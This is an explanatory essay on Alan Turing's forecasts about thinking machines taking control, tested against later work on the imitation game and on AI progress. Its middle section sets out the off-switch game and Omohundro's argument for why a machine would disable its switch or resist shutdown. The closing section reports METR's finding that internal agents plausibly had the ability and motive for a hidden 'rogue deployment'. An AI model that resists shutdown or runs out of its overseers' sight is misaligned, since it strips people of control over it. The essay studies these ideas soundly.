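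Gonçalves (2024) argues in *Passed the Turing Test* that Turing's humour has a serious target. He writes that Turing feared people in power would try to undermine intelligent machines to keep their dominance, and that Turing's vision is partly a warning against humanity's "over-dominant place in nature". The 1947 lecture strongly supports the first claim, and frightened intellectuals appear again in the Heretical Theory talk. Gonçalves goes too far when he adds that Turing suggested automation should affect people equally. Turing's remark that the masters were "liable to get replaced" as well as the servants is a forecast, not a principle of fairness. Satire on intellectuals also cannot explain all of Turing's remarks about machines taking control, because "our feeble powers" and "as a species" include everybody.

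### Was he warning people?

Many writers on AI risk read the passages as a plain warning. The best known is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In his opening statement to a US Senate hearing in July 2023, published in *AI Regulation*, he said that Turing "warned in 1951" that machines would take control, and added, "We have ignored this warning."

The remark about anxiety fits this reading, and so does Turing's use of the word "danger". His refusal to comfort his listeners fits it less well than people assume. He said that speakers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by claiming that a machine could never imitate some human characteristic, such as writing good English. "I cannot offer any such comfort", Turing said, because he believed no such limits existed. He was talking about what machines could imitate, not whether people would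 be safe from them. Proudfoot writes that Turing "ended chillingly" with these words, but three more sentences follow in the book. In the last one, Turing says that trying to make a thinking machine will help people greatly in finding out how they think themselves.

Turing's texts fit best with a sincere forecast by a man who was amused at how people, especially intellectuals, would react. People who give warnings usually want their listeners to act, but Turing asked for no delay or precautions and encouraged the research. He may well have been uneasy about what he predicted, but one sentence about anxiety is weak evidence of how uneasy he was.

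### Good's explosion and Russell's off switch

The remark about taking control has been in print since 1959, but the BBC passage only since 1999. Between those dates, Turing's wartime collaborator I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which would leave human intelligence far behind. This is a stronger reason to expect machines to outstrip people soon than Turing's, which was only that machines could converse with each other. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. It is unclear whether he took any of this from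 Turing.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague began with the BBC passage and asked how difficult it would be to carry out "Turing's idea" of switching a misbehaving machine off. They also cited an argument from a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro that may supply Turing's missing premise. A machine may have no interest in survival for its own sake, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not then achieve its goal. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

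In their game, a robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling its off switch if necessary, propose the plan and wait for a human to allow it or press the off switch, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it may be uncertain what that is.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 2, it gains nothing by waiting, and even the slightest chance that the human will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable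 the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make machines uncertain about their objectives. They acknowledged that the result depends on the human being fairly rational, and that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. Their game assumes a robot whose goal is already to do what is best for the human, so it does not show how to build one. The analysis shows that whether people can still use the switch depends on the machine's objective and how certain the machine is of it, a point Turing did not discuss.

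Turing's nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, argues for a different reason that pulling the plug will not work. In Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, he says that a system that can communicate with other computers and spread itself around the world "has escaped in the instant that it is invented". His argument assumes that the system could find enough computers elsewhere to run on.

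### What the quotations leave out

Later writers rarely quote the passages whole. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues join the words "this new danger" directly to "is certainly something which can give us anxiety", which makes Turing sound much more urgent than he does in the book. There the phrases belong to different sentences, and between them he says "if it comes at all", gives a limit of a millennium and calls the danger remote.

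The line about taking control is usually quoted without "for the sake of argument" and without the reference to *Erewhon*. Both are missing from the slides for Russell's lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* and from *Quotes*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The first omission does little harm, since Turing believed that thinking machines were possible, but the reference to *Erewhon* is the only hint of how he thought control would pass to the machines. Without it, readers may imagine a revolt.

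Other versions change Turing's meaning outright. The introduction to an opinion piece by Russell, in *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, says Turing concluded that "We should expect that machines will take control", which turns his "would have to expect" into a flat prediction. The notes to an episode of the podcast The Last Invention claim that he created his test to alert people when such machines were getting close. He had presented the test in print in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, not as an alarm.

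Russell quoted Turing again in February 2026, around the time of an international AI summit in New Delhi. The newspaper Kerala Kaumudi gave the sentence about "our feeble powers" in full, including the words "it seems probable". According to NDTV's *Humans Are Losing Control* (2026), Russell said that humanity still had no answer to how it would retain control and seemed to be losing it already. Market Realist reported that at the summit he spoke of AI systems taking control with human civilisation as "collateral damage". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the race between companies could risk human extinction. Turing made no such predictions, and he did not say whether people would be worse off under the machines. Butler, in his 1863 letter, had thought they would probably be better off.

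## How have Turing's forecasts turned out?

Turing made two dated forecasts about the imitation game. In 1950 he expected machines to do fairly well at it in five-minute conversations by about 2000. In 1952 he thought they would need at least another hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred. The first forecast came true between fourteen and twenty-five years late, depending on which test one accepts. The second now looks too cautious, because judges in a Finnish test in 2026 could ask a language model anything and still could not tell it from a person. AI systems also settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but they have not taken control.

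### The game of 1950

Turing started from a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. On Copeland's reading, the machine pretends to be human and plays against a human of either sex. The original game sets the standard, so if interrogators mix up the man and the woman in four games out of ten, the machine has to fool them about as often.

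Copeland stresses that success in the imitation game is a criterion for thinking and not a definition of it. Turing conceded in 1950 that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Such a machine could fail the game, so failure does not show that a machine cannot think. In the BBC discussion of January 1952, Turing said he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

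### The jury of 1952

In that discussion Turing also changed the imitation game. A jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one contestant at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and they judge many times. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of them. It may pause before answering or make spelling mistakes, and the jurors may say whatever they like, including that the contestant is only pretending to be a man.

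Copeland thinks the 1950 form of the test is better, because the 1952 form puts the machine at a disadvantage. In the 1952 form, jurors who are determined not to be fooled can call every doubtful contestant a machine. This does not help them in the three-player game of 1950, because they know that exactly one of the two contestants is human. Copeland's main evidence comes from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programmes. In January 2000, its jurors took people for computers ten times and never took a computer for a person. Psychiatrists had shown the same tendency in interviews with Parry, an early programme that simulated a paranoid patient. Four of their five mistakes were to take a human for a computer.

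This bias may have come more from the jurors of that period than from the format. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games but in only 60 per cent of those against a machine, so they were more likely to mistake a machine for a person than the reverse.

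### Seventy per cent after five minutes

Turing forecast in 1950 that "in about fifty years' time" computers would play the imitation game well enough that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the contestants correctly after "five minutes of questioning" (p. 449). The machine would therefore fool the interrogator in at least three games out of ten. Copeland notes that some writers have reported this backwards, as a forecast that machines would succeed seven times out of ten. Turing meant the 70 per cent only as a guess about how far machines would have got by then, but others have treated it as a pass mark.

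Computers fell far short of Turing's forecast that they would deceive judges three times in ten. None deceived a judge in the Loebner contest of January 2000, though the contest did not test the forecast exactly because it used the one-at-a-time format.

In 2014, at an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that Eugene Goostman, a programme posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. They based this on Turing's 70 per cent figure. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues object that the organisers mistook a prediction for a rule, and that the jury may have made allowances for a foreign child. The first objection is correct but has no bearing on whether the prediction came true. The second is more serious, although Turing was happy for machines to use tricks.

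Much better evidence came in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released a large three-player study. The journal version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants took turns as the interrogator and the human contestant. Each interrogator had a split screen, with a human on one side and a machine on the other, and up to five minutes to decide which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

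Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, the highest rate of any model, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. Both had instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator, their rates were 36 and 38 per cent respectively, still enough to meet Turing's forecast. LLaMa's 405 billion adjustable numbers take up several thousand times as much storage as the 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits Turing had thought sufficient.

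Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention. It won 23 per cent of its games overall and 27 per cent among the Prolific participants, just short of the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast. Some interrogators chose it as the human because it was sarcastic or rude and they thought an AI would not be. A machine could therefore come close to Turing's 30 per cent without anything resembling thought, at least when interrogators expect an AI to be polite.

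Few interrogators asked the sort of question Turing had in mind, such as a chess problem or a sum. Small talk occurred in 61 per cent of games, and questions testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now measures how human a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. This weakens the game as a criterion for thinking, but Turing's forecast was about the results of the game, and machines have now achieved those results.

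### Turing's own pass mark

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if interrogators did no better than chance. Turing's standard was how often interrogators err in the game between a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues played that game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 games between a man and a woman and 37 with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, all without a time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 games, or 43 per cent, but identified the computer in 36, so it failed badly by Turing's standard.

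Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that machines have passed the Turing test are premature, and suggest that their result may hold for other language models. That is too strong, given the model they tested and how they instructed it. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and they chose it over GPT-4 because it was cheaper. They told it to answer in formal language but make frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting. They also suspect that short time limits explain earlier passes, but in their own data the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right.

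The 43 per cent result is more useful. It is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so the chance level that other researchers use is probably close to the standard Turing wanted. GPT-4.5, with interrogators right 27 per cent of the time, would have beaten that standard comfortably. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so GPT-5 played in 150 of them, and interrogators were right in 41 per cent of those. The players in the two countries were different people, so the comparison is rough.

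### "At least 100 years"

In January 1952 Newman said it would be a long time before a machine could "stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say" (p. 495). Copeland takes this to mean that no machine would match the man-and-woman standard before 2052. Turing's words are weaker than that, since Newman had spoken only of a machine standing any chance.

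An unrestricted test would need ordinary jurors rather than experts, with no limits on their questions or time. In 1990 the psychologist Robert French proposed unmasking the machine by timing its responses, since people recognise "butter" faster just after seeing "bread". Copeland replies that the rules allow only questions, not laboratory equipment, and that Turing's reasons for excluding experts on machines apply equally to experts on minds.

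Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, came close to such a test in Finland in May 2026. Their 36 judges could ask anything, in Finnish, with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Each question went to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, which had written its own instructions for posing as a Finn. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, partly because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on. At the end, 17 judges correctly identified the model, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

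In 23 interim judgements, the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but only 2 of those judgements were right. The model had usually written the colloquial answer. Questions about personal experience and questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models worked somewhat better.

| Test | Machine | Time allowed | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 77% of 133 games |
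| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 5 minutes | 44% of 247 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 minutes | 27% of 254 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | 41% of 150 |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 97% of 37 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | No limit | 47% of 36 |

Taken literally, Turing's second forecast has failed, about 26 years before the century was up. It is less certain whether a machine has passed an unrestricted test in Copeland's fuller sense. The Finnish games were long but slow, with a median of five questions each. The software gave the model the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it, and nobody played the man-and-woman game for comparison. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argued that machines had so far passed only a very simple version of the test, and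 that unrestricted conversation would expose more weaknesses. The Finnish result counts against this, but nobody seems to have tried several hours of continuous questioning, which Jones and Bergen list as work still to do.

Other researchers have made the game harder. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged each other, and people still sometimes took models for humans. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass for a particular person among people who knew that person. Their system drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to distinguish this result from guessing. The organisers set the topics and forbade questions such as what birthday present the judge had given the person, so the test was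 far from "no questions barred".

### Newman's test

Near the end of the 1952 discussion, Newman proposed a more modest sign that a machine had begun to think. It would have to solve mathematical problems for which "no method is known", "in the way that ...". He said that a good mathematician does not try ideas at random, because the ideas that occur to him are already selected and one of the first few has a fair chance of working. If a machine could imitate this "sudden pounce on an idea", he believed everyone would agree that it had begun to think.

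Copeland calls this Newman's test, but he describes it as solving a problem for which no effective method exists, whereas Newman asked only for a problem that nobody yet knew how to solve. In logic, an effective method is a step-by-step procedure that is certain to give the answer, and Turing had proved in 1936 that some classes of problem have none.

Machines met that condition several times in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on most inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question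 About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reported that the company's system found the proof on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model.

Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that he guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. It concerns infinitely many cases, so no machine could have proved it by checking them one at a time.

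By Newman's wording, machines have begun to think, but he was wrong that everyone would agree. Jones and Bergen describe a continuing debate over whether language models are intelligent at all. Turing anticipated this in the same broadcast, remarking that as soon as people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work".

### A thousand or two

Newman also warned his colleagues against relying on faster machines. He said a routine that analysed chess completely would take an hour or two to write, but the Manchester computer would need thousands of millions of years to run it. He thought it most unlikely that engineers could ever increase the speeds of 1952 by "a factor of more than a thousand or two" (p. 503).

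The Manchester machine took about a thousandth of a second to add two numbers. One core of an ordinary laptop processor now does several thousand million additions a second, millions of times faster. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs more than 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, about 10<sup>15</sup> times as many as the Manchester machine. At that speed, Newman's thousands of millions of years would become a few minutes.

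Yet no computer has analysed chess completely, because doing so would take far longer than Newman estimated. The American mathematician Claude Shannon had put the number of possible games at around 10<sup>120</sup>. Newman greatly underestimated what engineers would achieve, but he was right that trying every possibility would not be enough. Turing had replied that brains manage such things in a reasonable time, so there must be a quicker way.

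### Busy understanding the machines

Turing predicted that intellectuals would be occupied with trying to understand what the machines meant, and this is coming true in theoretical computer science. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network and it makes no random choices, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

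People can also skip this work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee therefore requires a video in which an author explains each paper. Turing assumed that intellectuals would want to keep up with the machines, and did not foresee that a conference might have to require it.

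Turing also did not foresee that other programmes would do much of the checking. As a result, mathematicians can now be certain that a result is true well before any of them understands why. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Nobody could read it all, but the community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

### Outstripping people

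Turing also expected machines, once they could think, to soon surpass people. The best evidence on how fast they are improving comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. This kind of help is closer to I. J. Good's argument that machines would design better machines than to Turing's picture of machines sharpening their wits in conversation. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

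Despite faster progress, machines still fall short of people at some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

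Machines are now better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but worse than a competent employee at an ordinary research job. Turing's forecast did not allow for such an uneven result, because he wrote as if intelligence were a single quantity in which machines would match humans and then surpass them.

On control, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. The finding about motive bears on the premise missing from Turing's argument, that machines would seek control, but it is limited to what was plausible and to a minimal deployment. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models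 are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that some unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

Machines have not taken control. People still decide which models to train and release. If control passed gradually, as in *Erewhon*, tests like these would be a poor way to detect it, because they measure what machines can do, not how much people depend on them.
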